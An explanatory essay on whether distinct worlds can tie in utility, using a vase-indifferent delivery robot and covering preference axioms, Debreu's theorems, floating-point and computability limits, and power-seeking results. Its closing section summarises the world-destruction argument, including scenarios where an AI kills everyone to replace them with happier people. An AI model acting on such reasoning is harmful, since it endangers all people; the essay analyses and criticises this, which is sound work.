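# Exact ties in utility: whether two different worlds can have equal utility, and what that means for designing a utility function

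## Worlds, preferences and utility functions

In decision theory, a utility function assigns each possible world a real number, with higher numbers for worlds the agent prefers. A world here means a complete way things could go, including its whole history. Economists use utility functions to describe what people want, while designers of artificial agents use them to specify what a machine should bring about. The definition allows two different worlds to have exactly the same number, in which case they tie.

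For example, a delivery robot has to carry a parcel down a hallway with a vase in it. The designer has set the robot's utility at 10 if the parcel arrives and 0 if it does not, so the utility does not depend on the vase. If we ignore every other detail, there are four worlds.

| Parcel | Vase | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| delivered | intact | 10 |
| delivered | broken | 10 |
| undelivered | intact | 0 |
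| undelivered | broken | 0 |

The table has two ties. Both worlds with a delivered parcel have the number 10, and both worlds without one have the number 0, although most people would care which world in each pair came about. In decision theory these numbers stand for preferences, so the ties commit the robot to a particular ranking of the worlds in each pair.

### Preferences over worlds

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, treat an agent's preferences as answers to a questionnaire. For every pair of options x and y, the agent answers that it prefers x to y, prefers y to x, or regards the two as equally desirable. A single relation, "at least as good as", can record all three answers. The agent strictly prefers x to y when x is at least as good as y and y is not at least as good as x. The agent is indifferent when it compares the two and judges each to be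 at least as good as the other.

Economists call the relation a preference relation only if it meets two conditions. The first, completeness, requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, so the questionnaire doesn't allow the answer "I cannot compare these". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives a pair of options for which someone might want that answer: two more people in the world learn to read, or two more people reach the age of sixty. Someone who has no ranking of these may have a preferential gap, which differs from indifference because the lack of preference survives at least some small improvements to one option.

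Whether rationality demands completeness depends on what a preference is. Some economists identify preferences with choices, which makes completeness automatic, since the agent must end up choosing something. Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains the choice, and many of them see no reason why an agent must have a judgment about every pair. Following Richard Jeffrey, they tend to require only that it be possible to fill in the missing comparisons without breaking the other conditions.

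The dispute makes no difference to the robot. Any two real numbers are either equal or unequal, so a ranking based on numbers is complete, even for comparisons the designer never considered. Because the designer left out the vase, the function ranks worlds that differ only in the vase as equal, rather than leaving them unranked.

The other condition is transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The usual defence is that an agent with circular preferences can lose money for nothing. In the version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. She walks into the shop with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now owns the stamp she came in with and is thirty cents poorer.

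Transitivity applies to indifference as well, which makes a tie stricter than everyday speech suggests. The same entry describes a row of 1,000 cups of coffee, the first without sugar and each of the others with one grain more than the cup before. A drinker who cannot taste the difference between neighbouring cups might call every neighbouring pair equally good. By transitivity, the first cup would then be exactly as good as the last, which holds 999 grains, but the drinker plainly prefers the first. So being unable to tell two options apart should not count as indifference in the strict sense. Some theorists handle such cases by counting a preference only when the difference in utility exceeds a fixed threshold. An ordinary utility function has no threshold, so a world worth 10 and a world worth 9.999 are not tied.

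People's preferences are not reliably transitive, even when they declare a tie. Osborne and Rubinstein asked readers online 36 questions about nine holiday packages, and only 15% of roughly 1,300 sets of answers were free of violations. Two of the packages were the same weekend in Paris with the features listed in a different order. Almost everyone called these two equal, yet a quarter of the respondents compared them with a third Paris package in ways that broke transitivity. Osborne and Rubinstein call the questionnaire exhausting and designed it to bring out violations, so the figures are little evidence of how often people contradict themselves on easier comparisons. They are still some reason to be cautious about treating a person's statement that two things are equal as proof of an exact tie.

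### From preferences to numbers

A function U represents a preference relation when, for all worlds x and y:

U(x) ≥ U(y) exactly when x is at least as good as y.

A tie in utility means that the agent is indifferent between the two worlds. If U(x) = U(y), then U(x) ≥ U(y) and U(y) ≥ U(x), so each world is at least as good as the other, which is how we defined indifference. Conversely, if the agent is indifferent between two worlds, any function that represents its preferences must give them the same number.

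When the number of options is finite, every complete and transitive preference relation has a utility function. Infinite sets need further conditions. Osborne and Rubinstein build the function for the finite case by assigning 1 to every option at the bottom of the ranking and setting those options aside, then assigning 2 to every option at the bottom of what remains, and so on until none are left. Tied options therefore get the same number. In the robot example, both undelivered worlds get 1 and both delivered worlds get 2.

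Mathematicians call these batches equivalence classes, and economists also call them indifference sets. Every world belongs to exactly one class, and two worlds are equally good if and only if they are in the same class. A utility function ranks the classes but not the worlds within a class.

A class may hold a single world. If every class does, there are no ties, but the definition of a utility function does not require this. Logicians call the extra condition antisymmetry, which means that two options are each at least as good as the other only if they are the same option. Osborne and Rubinstein's book has an example of a ranking that meets this condition. A visitor to a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats wants above all to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far left as possible. Each of the 2,000 seats therefore gets a different utility. If she cared only about the row, the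 seats would fall into 40 classes of 50.

The fewer things an agent cares about, the coarser its classes of equally desirable worlds. *Separability*, a chapter of the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, gives the example of a person whose only basic desires are to be rich and to be famous. All the worlds in which this person is both are equally desirable, whatever else happens in them, and the same is true within each of the other three combinations. If an agent cares about ten independent yes-or-no matters, there are 1,024 combinations, and each still covers all the worlds that differ only in other respects.

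The robot's utility depends on one yes-or-no matter, so all possible worlds fall into two classes. The vase is just one of the differences that don't affect utility. Each row of the table stands for a vast number of complete histories, with different weather outside and different paint on the walls, and all the histories in a row have equal utility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences, some theorists find complete worlds unrealistic as objects of preference and would rather rank smaller alternatives that cover only the aspects under consideration. The four rows are such alternatives, and working with them is harmless as long as one remembers that the aspects left out produce ties too.

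Two worlds can also tie when they differ in things the agent cares about. In the textbook's example, wealth adds 2 to a world's utility and fame adds 1, so the four combinations score 3, 2, 1 and 0, and none tie. If each added 1 instead, being rich and obscure would tie with being poor and famous, because the gain in wealth would exactly offset the loss of fame. The robot's ties arise more simply, because its utility function gives the vase no weight.

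### Ordinal and cardinal utility

So far only the order of the numbers has mattered. Utility of this kind is ordinal, and any relabelling that keeps the order works equally well. The designer could replace 10 and 0 with 2 and 1, or with 1,000 and −3, and the robot would rank the four worlds as before. Both ties would remain, because a relabelling that keeps the order gives equal numbers to worlds that had equal numbers before.

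Ordering the possible worlds is not enough to rank actions with uncertain results. Such an action is a lottery, a set of possible worlds with a probability for each, and to rank lotteries we want to average the utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory shows why ordinal numbers don't allow this. An even gamble between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, while one between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5, so the first looks better. But if the numbers convey only order, we may change the 5 to a 10, and then the second gamble averages 5 and looks better. A tie between gambles would also depend on which numbers we chose. Both gambles average 3 if we replace the 5 with a 6, but not if we replace it with a 7.

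Cardinal utility fixes this by giving meaning to the distances between numbers. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares it to temperature. The zero and the unit of a temperature scale are conventions, which is why 10 degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit, but once we choose them, the number for every temperature is determined. In the same way, two cardinal utility functions U and V describe the same preferences over lotteries only if V = aU + b for some positive number a and some number b.

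Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure such distances from preferences. Suppose that someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. Now offer a choice between Bangkok for certain and a gamble between the other two cities, and adjust the odds until the person is indifferent. If that happens when the gamble gives Cardiff a chance of 3/4, then Bangkok has the same utility as the gamble:

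¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾.

The left-hand side is the expected utility of the gamble, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each multiplied by its probability. We measure utility by finding the point of indifference, much as we read a weight from a balance when its pans are level.

The robot's actions can tie in the same way. Suppose a short route past the vase has a 60% chance of delivering the parcel and leaving the vase intact, a 30% chance of delivering the parcel and breaking the vase, and a 10% chance of failing to deliver the parcel but leaving the vase intact. Its expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. A longer route avoids the vase and delivers the parcel 90% of the time, so its expected utility is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0, which is also 9. The two routes tie, although the short one has a 30% chance of breaking the vase.

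### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Averaging is not the only conceivable way to judge a lottery. In 1944 von Neumann and Morgenstern set out conditions, or axioms, under which an agent's preferences over lotteries are exactly those of an agent that ranks them by expected utility. In plain terms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
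- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if B is at least as good as A, then putting B in the place of A inside a larger lottery, with everything else the same, never makes that lottery worse.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth, reduction, under which two lotteries are equally good if they lead to the same results with the same overall probabilities, however many stages each has. The Stanford entry treats reduction as a technical assumption.

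Each of the four axioms has critics. Some people object to continuity because they think no chance of death, however small, is worth accepting for ten dollars. The standard reply is that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar bill. Many people violate independence in a pattern of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in the early 1950s. They prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. The second choice only removes a 66% chance of $2,400 from both options, which under independence should not change their preference. Decision theorists still disagree about whether these people are making a mistake.

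The theorem holds in both directions, so if an agent maximises expected utility, its preferences satisfy all the axioms, whatever numbers the designer writes down. By the independence axiom, if two worlds are equally good, replacing one with the other inside any lottery leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. Since the worlds with an intact and a broken vase are tied, the robot is indifferent between any two plans that differ only in how likely they are to break the vase, such as the two routes that both came out at 9.

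There is nothing incoherent about this either. The axioms constrain how preferences fit together, not what they are about, so a function that gives vases no weight satisfies them as well as one that puts vases above parcels. If the designer wanted the vase to survive, the problem is not that the robot's preferences are inconsistent. Could the designer have written a function without ties, or does every function over enough worlds have some? What does the robot do when two routes both score 9? Given the answers, what should the designer do about ties?

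## Deciding whether exact ties can be avoided

The designer could easily have avoided ties between the four worlds in the hallway, for example by giving them the numbers 11, 10, 1 and 0. Ties between complete histories are harder to avoid, because there may be infinitely many histories and they may vary continuously. A simple argument suggests that exact ties should never arise even then, while several theorems show that some ties are unavoidable. The argument and the theorems are consistent because they start from different assumptions about where the utilities come from.

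### The probability-zero argument

Suppose we draw the utilities of two worlds independently and uniformly at random from the real numbers between 0 and 10. Each pair of draws is a point in a square, and the worlds tie only if the point lies on the diagonal. The diagonal has no area, so the probability of a tie is zero. A thousand worlds make 499,500 pairs, but the probability that at least one pair ties is no more than the sum of the pairs' probabilities, which is still zero. The same holds for a countably infinite set of worlds, meaning one whose members we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on.

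Adding up the probabilities of individual ties no longer works when there are too many worlds to put in even an infinite list. Suppose one world has a random utility between 0 and 10, and for every number in that range there is another world with exactly that utility. The random world has probability zero of tying with any particular one of the others, but it is certain to tie with one of them.

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a version for reinforcement learning, in which an agent collects a reward from each state of its environment that it visits. Each way of acting produces a visit distribution, a list of how much time the agent can expect to spend in each state, with later visits counting for less. Its value is the sum of these times, each multiplied by the state's reward. If x and x′ are two different visit distributions and r is the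 list of rewards, they tie only when

(x − x′) · r = 0.

This is a single linear equation in the rewards. With three states, its solutions form a plane in three-dimensional space, and a plane has no volume. If the rewards come from a distribution with a probability density, they satisfy the equation with probability zero. So with probability one, a finite set of options has a single best option.

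The robot's two routes show both the force of the argument and its weakness. Let a be the utility of a delivery with the vase intact, b the utility of a delivery with the vase broken, and c the utility of no delivery with the vase intact. The short route and the long route tie when

0.6a + 0.3b + 0.1c = 0.9a + 0.1c,

which simplifies to a = b. If we drew a and b at random, this would almost surely not happen. In the designer's function, a and b are both 10.

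An event with probability zero can still occur. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that almost every reward function has a unique optimal visit distribution at each state, but that a constant reward function makes every visit distribution optimal.

Some ties also remain no matter how rewards are randomly drawn. If two actions lead to the same next states with the same probabilities, they tie under every reward function, as two buttons wired to the same motor would. If an agent maximises its average reward over an endless future, temporary differences don't affect that average, so two histories that differ only in their first thousand steps tie whatever the rewards are.

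Theorems about typical reward functions differ in how much they rely on the absence of ties. Turner and colleagues' main results show that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. One step of the proofs uses the argument that ties have probability zero. If a reward function has several options tied for best, an arbitrarily small change to it can make one of them the only best option. So every reward function has at least one best option that is uniquely best for some reward function.

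The main results hold even if there are ties. They apply to any distribution of rewards, even one that is certain to pick a function with a reward of 1 in one state and 0 everywhere else. For example, suppose going left leads to one final state, while going right allows a choice of two. If one final state has a reward of 1 and the others 0, going right is strictly better in two of the three possible cases. The two final states with a reward of 0 always tie, but this does not affect the count. But the lemma that the best option is unique holds only for distributions with a density, and it does not show whether a particular function a designer has written by hand has a unique best option.

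### Functions that count, add or cap

A designer rarely chooses a separate number for each world. The robot's function assigns only two values to four worlds, so some worlds must tie.

Counting more things in the utility function adds possible values, but it adds possible worlds much faster. If the robot has 20 different parcels and its utility is the number it delivers, there are 21 possible values and 1,048,576 combinations of delivered and undelivered parcels. It can deliver exactly ten of them in 184,756 ways, all of which tie.

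Weighted sums can also tie when a gain in one feature exactly offsets a loss in another, as in the example of wealth and fame. Random weights would almost surely avoid such ties, because an exact offset again requires the weights to satisfy a linear equation. But designers like round numbers and often give similar things the same weight on purpose, sometimes for moral reasons.

A cap on utility produces ties even when the underlying quantity is continuous. Suppose the robot's utility equals the percentage of charge left in its battery, up to a cap of 80, and the charge is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. Two independent worlds both end up above the cap with probability 0.2 × 0.2, so they tie 4% of the time. Their charges almost surely differ, but both worlds have a utility of 80.

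The designer could make the probability of an exact tie zero again by adding a little random noise to the utility of each world. The robot would then prefer one colour of wall paint to another, and might take a slightly less reliable route to get the colour it prefers.

### More worlds than real numbers

If there are more worlds than real numbers, no utility function can give every world a different number. Such a collection of worlds is at least conceivable. Imagine a line on which each point is black or white, independently of the others, and count each colouring as a world. Georg Cantor's diagonal argument shows that there are more colourings than real numbers, so if every colouring has a real number as its utility, at least two must tie.

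We can build a new colouring by painting each point r black if r is the utility of some colouring in which r is white, and white otherwise. The new colouring has a utility, u. If the point u is black in it, then u is white in some colouring with utility u. But if no two colourings tie, only the new colouring has utility u, so u would have to be white in it, which is a contradiction. If u is white in the new colouring, then the rule makes it black, which is also a contradiction. So at least two colourings must tie.

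An agent might still rank all these colourings strictly. No real-valued utility function could represent that ranking, because it would need a different number for each colouring.

This argument applies only to worlds that can vary without restriction at every point, so most designers can set it aside. An agent that receives one of finitely many signals at each step has only countably many finite histories, and no more infinite histories than there are real numbers. Worlds described by quantities that vary continuously over space are also no more numerous than the real numbers, because a continuous function's values at the points with rational coordinates determine all its other values.

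### Continuous functions of two quantities

Continuity forces ties in much more ordinary cases. Suppose the robot's utility depends on delivery time and remaining battery charge, and small changes in either change the utility only slightly. Each world is then a point on a plane, with time on one axis and charge on the other. Some worlds must tie, even if the utility is not the same everywhere.

Suppose that worlds are the points of a plane, utility is continuous, and there are no ties. If we remove a world whose utility is neither the highest nor the lowest, the rest of the plane is still in one piece, since we can walk around the missing point. No other world had the removed world's utility, so the remaining utilities have a gap, with values on both sides. But a continuous function on a set that is in one piece cannot skip a value between two others. So another world must have had the same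 utility as the one we removed.

These ties are common. If two paths connect a world worth 2 to a world worth 8 and meet only at those two worlds, the utility must pass through 5 on each path, so two different worlds are worth 5. There are infinitely many such paths, so infinitely many worlds are worth 5, and the same is true of every other value between 2 and 8. For example, if the utility is the percentage of charge left minus twice the delivery time in minutes, arriving after 5 minutes with 50% charge ties with arriving after 10 minutes with 60%.

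With just one continuous quantity, the designer can avoid ties by making utility always increase or always decrease as the quantity grows. With two or more, a function without ties cannot be continuous. One such function takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and alternates their decimal digits, so that 0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324. Provided we write each number in a standard way, different pairs always give different results. But the ranking is bizarre, because a tiny change in the first number can matter about as much as a large change in the second. If the second number stays at 0.9 while the first rises from 0.1999 to 0.2, the result jumps from about 0.199 to 0.29. Raising the second number from 0 to 0.9 with the first at 0.1999 also adds only 0.09.

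An agent cannot avoid exact ties by ranking worlds without numbers. In 1954 the economist Gérard Debreu proved, roughly, that a complete, transitive and continuous preference relation has a continuous utility function, under conditions that the plane satisfies. Preferences are continuous if, whenever a sequence of worlds approaches x and every world in the sequence is at least as good as y, x is too, and likewise for "at most as good as".

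The proof uses the points with rational coordinates, which form a countable set but lie arbitrarily close to every point of the plane. Whenever one world is better than another, continuity ensures that a rational point lies between them in the ranking. We can assign numbers to the rational points one at a time, since there is always another number between any two, and then give every other world a number that matches its place in the ranking. Debreu's original proof had a gap, which he fixed in 1964.

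Together, the two results show that an agent with complete, transitive and continuous preferences over the plane must be indifferent between some pairs of distinct points. To avoid such ties, it would have to give up at least one of the three conditions.

In 1960 Debreu added conditions under which the utility function is a sum with one term for each quantity. At least three quantities must matter, and preferences over any group of them must not depend on the values at which the others are fixed. In such a sum, a gain in one quantity can usually offset a small loss in another exactly. Designers who write an objective as a weighted sum of continuous measurements therefore create exact ties, whatever weights they choose.

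### The lexicographic order

A lexicographic order ranks the points of the plane without ties. It compares worlds by their first quantity, and by their second only when the first is equal, as a dictionary orders words by their letters. If the robot ranks worlds by delivery speed first and battery charge second, two worlds are equally good only if they match in both. No real-valued function represents this order, even though the plane has no more points than the line, so there are enough real numbers to assign a different one to each point.

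To see why, suppose that U does represent it. For every speed x, a full battery is better than an empty one, so U(x, full) is greater than U(x, empty). Between any two different real numbers there is a rational number, so we can choose a rational number q(x) between these two utilities. Now take a higher speed z. Since speed comes first, even an empty battery at speed z beats a full one at speed x:

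U(x, empty) < q(x) < U(x, full) < U(z, empty) < q(z) < U(z, full).

So q(x) and q(z) are different, and every speed has its own rational number. But the possible speeds, like the real numbers, are uncountable, and there are only countably many rational numbers, so no such U can exist.

Debreu's theorem does not apply to this order because the order has sudden jumps. A faster delivery with an empty battery is better than a slower one with a full battery, however small the difference in speed, but when the speeds are equal, the delivery with the full battery is better.

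The argument used only two levels of charge, so it also applies to the vase, which is either intact or broken. Suppose the designer wants faster deliveries always to count as better, with speed measured as a continuous quantity, and wants the robot to prefer an intact vase when speeds are equal. Each speed then has two worlds that need different utilities. A real-valued utility function that always ranks faster deliveries higher has to leave some of these pairs tied, and this would still be true if the designer wanted the vase broken at some speeds and intact at others.

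The designer can avoid ties when the quantities are whole numbers. If the robot counts delivered parcels and there is one vase, the designer can give 2 for each parcel and 1 for the vase. Another delivery then always outweighs the vase, and no two combinations tie. For continuous quantities, the designer could use a number system that includes infinitesimals, or rank the utilities by priority and use the lower ones to break ties, but neither method gives each world a single real number.

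### Ties between lotteries and sure outcomes

Even if no two worlds tie, an agent that satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms is indifferent between some lotteries whenever three worlds have different values to it. Suppose a delivery is worth 10 to the robot, leaving the parcel with a neighbour is worth 4, and failing is worth 0. Leaving the parcel with a neighbour then ties with a gamble that has a 40% chance of delivery and a 60% chance of failure, just as the middle option, Bangkok, ties with a gamble in the holiday example.

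The continuity axiom requires a tie like this one even if no utility function has been defined. As the lottery's chance of a delivery rises from 0 to 1, the lottery goes from worse than the neighbour to better, so the preference must change at some probability. At that probability the lottery can't be strictly worse, because by continuity it would still be worse at a slightly higher probability. It can't be strictly better either, because it would still be better at a slightly lower one. By completeness, the agent must then be indifferent between the lottery and the neighbour.

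One tie implies many others. By the independence axiom, an equal mix of the sure outcome and the tied lottery has the same value as either one. This mix gives a 50% chance of the neighbour, a 20% chance of a delivery and a 30% chance of failure, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 4. The same is true of a mix in any other proportion, so a whole line of lotteries is worth exactly 4.

These ties depend on having three levels of value and a free choice of probabilities. If every result is worth either 10 or 0, lotteries with different chances of a delivery have different expected utilities. And if all the probabilities are multiples of one eighth, no lottery between delivery and failure ties with the neighbour, because a tie would require a probability of 0.4. But restricting the probabilities may not help if the outcomes are continuous. For example, a 50–50 lottery between 10 and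 0 is worth 5, and if the sure outcomes cover every value from 0 to 10, one of them is also worth 5. Debreu also gave conditions, in 1960, under which comparisons involving only 50–50 lotteries are enough to fix a cardinal utility.

### Removing ties from a countable set

When the worlds are countable, a designer can refine any complete and transitive ranking into one without ties. The designer lists the worlds in some order and ranks tied worlds by their places in the list, leaving every strict preference unchanged. To turn the new ranking into a utility function, the designer gives the kth world in the list a weight of 1/2ᵏ and sets each world's utility to the total weight of the worlds ranked below it. If w ranks above v, then v and every world below v rank below w, so w has higher utility than v.

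Suppose the robot's list is, in order, delivered and intact, delivered and broken, undelivered and intact, undelivered and broken. Their weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. If we break each tie in favor of the earlier world, the utilities are 7/16, 3/16, 1/16 and 0. Every delivery is still better than every failure, and the robot now prefers an intact vase to a broken one.

But the order of the list was arbitrary. If the worlds with a broken vase had come first, the robot would prefer to break the vase, although nobody had asked for this. In a larger set of worlds, the same procedure would create preferences about the weather and the paint.

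The new preferences can also be surprisingly strong if the robot uses these numbers to choose between lotteries. A certain delivery with a broken vase is worth 3/16. With the vase intact, a one-in-three chance of delivery is worth the same:

⅓ × 7/16 + ⅔ × 1/16 = 3/16.

So to save the vase, the robot would accept a nearly two-thirds risk of failing to deliver. The formula preserves the order of the worlds but not the differences in utility between them.

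The designer can keep the differences in utility close to the original ones by adding only 0.001 for an intact vase. A guaranteed delivery with a broken vase is then worth 10, and to keep the vase whole, the robot will accept a risk of failed delivery of up to 1 in 10,000. Any positive bonus makes the robot accept some risk of failure. Ties between lotteries also remain, because the four worlds now have more than two levels of value.

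### Ties from finite precision

A computer stores numbers with limited precision, which creates ties between worlds that the designer's formula gives different utilities. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 binary digits of precision. It can represent 16,777,216, which is 2²⁴, but the next number it can represent is 16,777,218. The sum 16,777,216 + 1 falls halfway between them, and the usual rounding rule returns 16,777,216.

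Suppose the robot adds 1 to a running total in this format for every parcel it delivers. Once the total reaches 16,777,216, it stops growing, so all worlds with more deliveries tie. If the robot instead counted the next two parcels by adding 2 in one step, the total would rise to 16,777,218. Whether two worlds tie can therefore depend on the order in which a program does its additions.

Rounding can also break a tie that exists in the formula. In the common 64-bit floating-point format, 0.1 + 0.2 gives a result slightly larger than the stored value of 0.3. A robot comparing a plan worth 0.1 + 0.2 with one worth 0.3 would therefore prefer the first, although the formula gives them equal utility.

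The limit on precision also changes the probability-zero argument. 32 bits can represent at most 2³², or about 4.3 billion, different values, so any larger number of worlds must include a tie. If each world's utility is equally likely to be any of these values, two given worlds tie with a probability of about 1 in 4.3 billion. But 77,000 worlds make almost 3 billion pairs, so the chance of at least one tie is about even. The same reasoning explains the birthday problem, where 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. With 2⁶⁴ equally likely values, an even chance of a tie takes about 5 billion worlds. If utilities cluster around a few values, it takes fewer worlds.

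### Confirming that two utilities are equal

A program can avoid rounding by working with exact fractions, and then it can always check whether two utilities are equal. It will find that both of the robot's routes are worth exactly 9. Equality is harder to check when a program can only approximate the utilities, such as the sum of an infinite series of future rewards. A real number is computable if some program can calculate it to any precision we request. To compare two computable numbers, we can calculate both more and more precisely. If they differ, the difference eventually shows, but if they are equal, none ever appears, and we never know whether to stop or calculate more digits.

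No algorithm can confirm every exact tie, even when both utilities can be calculated to any precision. For any computer program P, let e be 1/2ⁿ if P stops after n steps and 0 if it never stops. We can calculate e to any precision by running P for long enough, because if P is still running after k steps, e is smaller than 1/2ᵏ. Suppose one world has a utility of 10 and another has a utility of 10 − e. They tie if and only if P never stops. An algorithm that could confirm every such tie could therefore confirm that P never stops whenever that is true. If P does stop, running it will show that. Doing both at once would determine whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every program.

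The same obstacle affects idealised agents. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises expected reward across a weighted mixture of a vast class of possible environments. The paper shows that AIXI's choices are not even limit computable, which means that no program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right choice, even if nobody has to be able to tell when it has settled. Ties are one of the two reasons. Any fixed order is enough to pick between tied actions, but the agent first has to find out whether they are tied. The other reason is how the standard definition of AIXI treats environments that may end.

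In one of their proofs, Leike and Hutter build an environment with two actions. The first never gives a reward, and the second gives one only if the answer to a mathematical question is yes. If an agent takes the first action whenever the two tie, its choice therefore reveals the answer. Leike and Hutter choose questions that no program can answer, even in the limit.

Leike and Hutter avoid testing two exact values for equality by accepting actions that are nearly the best. For some tolerance ε, a program calculates the value of each action to within ε/2, rounds the results to a grid, and takes the highest, using a fixed order if the rounded values are equal. If the agent knows its environment, and a program can compute both the environment's probabilities and the weights on future rewards, then a program can also compute a nearly optimal policy. They show only that an exactly optimal policy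 is limit computable. With the tolerance, the program no longer distinguishes exact ties from near ones, so its fixed order will sometimes pick a slightly worse action.

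## Deciding which worlds ought to be equal

A designer can break the tie between a world with an intact vase and one with a broken vase by adding a small bonus for the intact vase, but whether to add it doesn't follow from any theorem about utility functions. Some ties are oversights, while others reflect a moral view, such as the view that everyone's happiness counts equally. To decide which worlds ought to tie, the designer has to decide which features of a world give it value.

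### Features that count

Two worlds that match in every feature that matters must have equal utility, as with the person who wanted only wealth and fame. If g(w) lists the values of those features in world w, the utility function has the form U(w) = f(g(w)), so U(x) = U(y) whenever g(x) = g(y).

Askell (2018), in *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics*, separates two parts of theories that add up value: what has value for its own sake, and how to combine it. Hedonists, for example, hold that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves, so a beautiful view counts only through the pleasure it causes. Two hedonists may still disagree about ties if one ranks worlds by total welfare and the other by average welfare. Five people with a welfare of 10 each have the same total as ten people with 5 each, but twice the average. If the ten people had 10 each instead, the averages would be equal,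 but the five people would have half the total.

Two worlds that differ only in the position of a grain of sand on an empty beach tie exactly for a hedonist, provided the difference never affects anyone's experience. In the coffee example, one more grain of sugar was too little to taste, but the extra grains added up over many cups. Moving a million grains of sand still makes no difference to a hedonist if no experience changes. Someone who values untouched nature for its own sake would also care about the state of the beach, so for them the worlds would not tie.

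People can also agree on a feature but disagree about how to count it. In *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, Wei Dai imagines that humanity lives in a simulation, with 100 identical copies running on separate machines and never diverging. The organisation that runs them is short of money and can either keep one copy for certain or gamble on a 1% chance of keeping all 100 and a 99% chance of losing them all. Each option keeps one copy on average, so they tie if every copy adds the same value. If extra copies add nothing, the certain option is 100 times as good. Dai prefers the certain option but has no theory that explains why. One reader replied that indifference here was counterintuitive but not wrong.

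Anonymity is the principle that swapping which person has which life leaves a world's value unchanged. Suppose Ann has a welfare of 7 and Ben has 5, and in another world Ann has 5 and Ben has 7. Under anonymity, these worlds are equally good, even though the swap matters a great deal to both people. The list of features then includes how many people have each level of welfare, but not who they are. A plain sum satisfies anonymity because both worlds add up to 12, but a sum that counts Ann twice violates it because the totals are 19 and 17.

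Anonymity alone does not determine whether either world ties with a third in which Ann and Ben both have 6. All three worlds have the same total, but an anonymous function that gives weight to equality could rank the third higher. Supporters of anonymity also usually assume that the people are alike in other morally relevant ways, for example that neither is owed anything because of a promise.

### Replacing everyone

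Now suppose two strangers live instead of Ann and Ben, one with welfare 7 and the other with welfare 5. Anonymity within a fixed population does not cover this world, because no swap between Ann and Ben produces it. But if only total welfare matters, it ties with the other two.

Many people accept this when they compare two possible populations, but it is harder to accept once Ann and Ben exist and somebody could replace them. In 1984 the philosopher Dale Jamieson described the objection that a utilitarian must allow painlessly killing everyone alive, as long as equally happy people take their place. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson 2019) develops versions in which the replacements are slightly better off in total. In one, the people who die live in a paradise without any suffering.

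Such a small gain is enough because the two outcomes would otherwise be tied. Suppose 1,000 people can each expect another 50 units of welfare, or 50,000 in total, and somebody could kill them and create others who would have the same total. In the version of utilitarianism that Knutsson considers, an act is right if no alternative leads to a greater sum of welfare, so killing and replacing everyone is right, and so is leaving them alone. If the new people would have 50,001 units, killing and replacing everyone becomes the only right act.

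Knutsson compares traditional utilitarianism with negative utilitarianism, the view that we should aim only to minimise suffering. Critics often reject negative utilitarianism because it seems to recommend destroying the world. Knutsson argues that traditional utilitarianism is at least as vulnerable to arguments of this kind, and he considers three replies that utilitarians might make.

They can accept the conclusion. Torbjörn Tännsjö, a utilitarian philosopher, has written warmly about humans giving way to wiser and happier successors, although he may have a peaceful and gradual change in mind. Knutsson answers that killing is easiest to excuse when it prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker. Creating more happiness does not seem to him a good enough reason to kill, and anyone who accepts the conclusion has to give up that judgment.

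Utilitarians can also reply that killing everyone would hardly ever be the best option in practice, because an attempt might fail and ruin the future, and because there are strong reasons to cooperate with people who have other values. Knutsson thinks it plausible that a careful, peaceful approach to advanced AI would be best by utilitarian standards. But he also describes scenarios in which an agent becomes so confident that an AI will pursue the right values that having the AI kill everyone becomes optimal. If utilitarians rely on this reply, people's safety depends on practical obstacles to killing them, and a more capable agent would face fewer of those obstacles.

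The remaining reply is that people do more good by following firm rules against killing than by calculating the consequences of each act. Knutsson points out that the theory would still count the killing as right whenever it had the best results. The best rules might also differ between people, and a dictator or a president might do the most good by being willing to kill in extreme cases. If a machine maximises its utility function directly, the rule would have to be part of that function or a limit on what the machine may do.

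### End states and histories

These replies leave the ranking of worlds unchanged, but another option is to make the ranking depend on how a world came about. Suppose the robot breaks the vase and buys an identical one before anyone notices. If only the end state counts, this has the same utility as never breaking the vase. A utility function over whole histories can rank the two differently. It can also distinguish a population that grew up naturally from an identical one created after a massacre.

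But using whole histories is not enough to protect people, because the function also has to count the killing itself as bad. Total welfare over all time is a function of whole histories, and maximizing it meant replacing 1,000 people for a gain of one unit. A function of the end state alone is even more permissive, because it can leave out the years that the victims lose.

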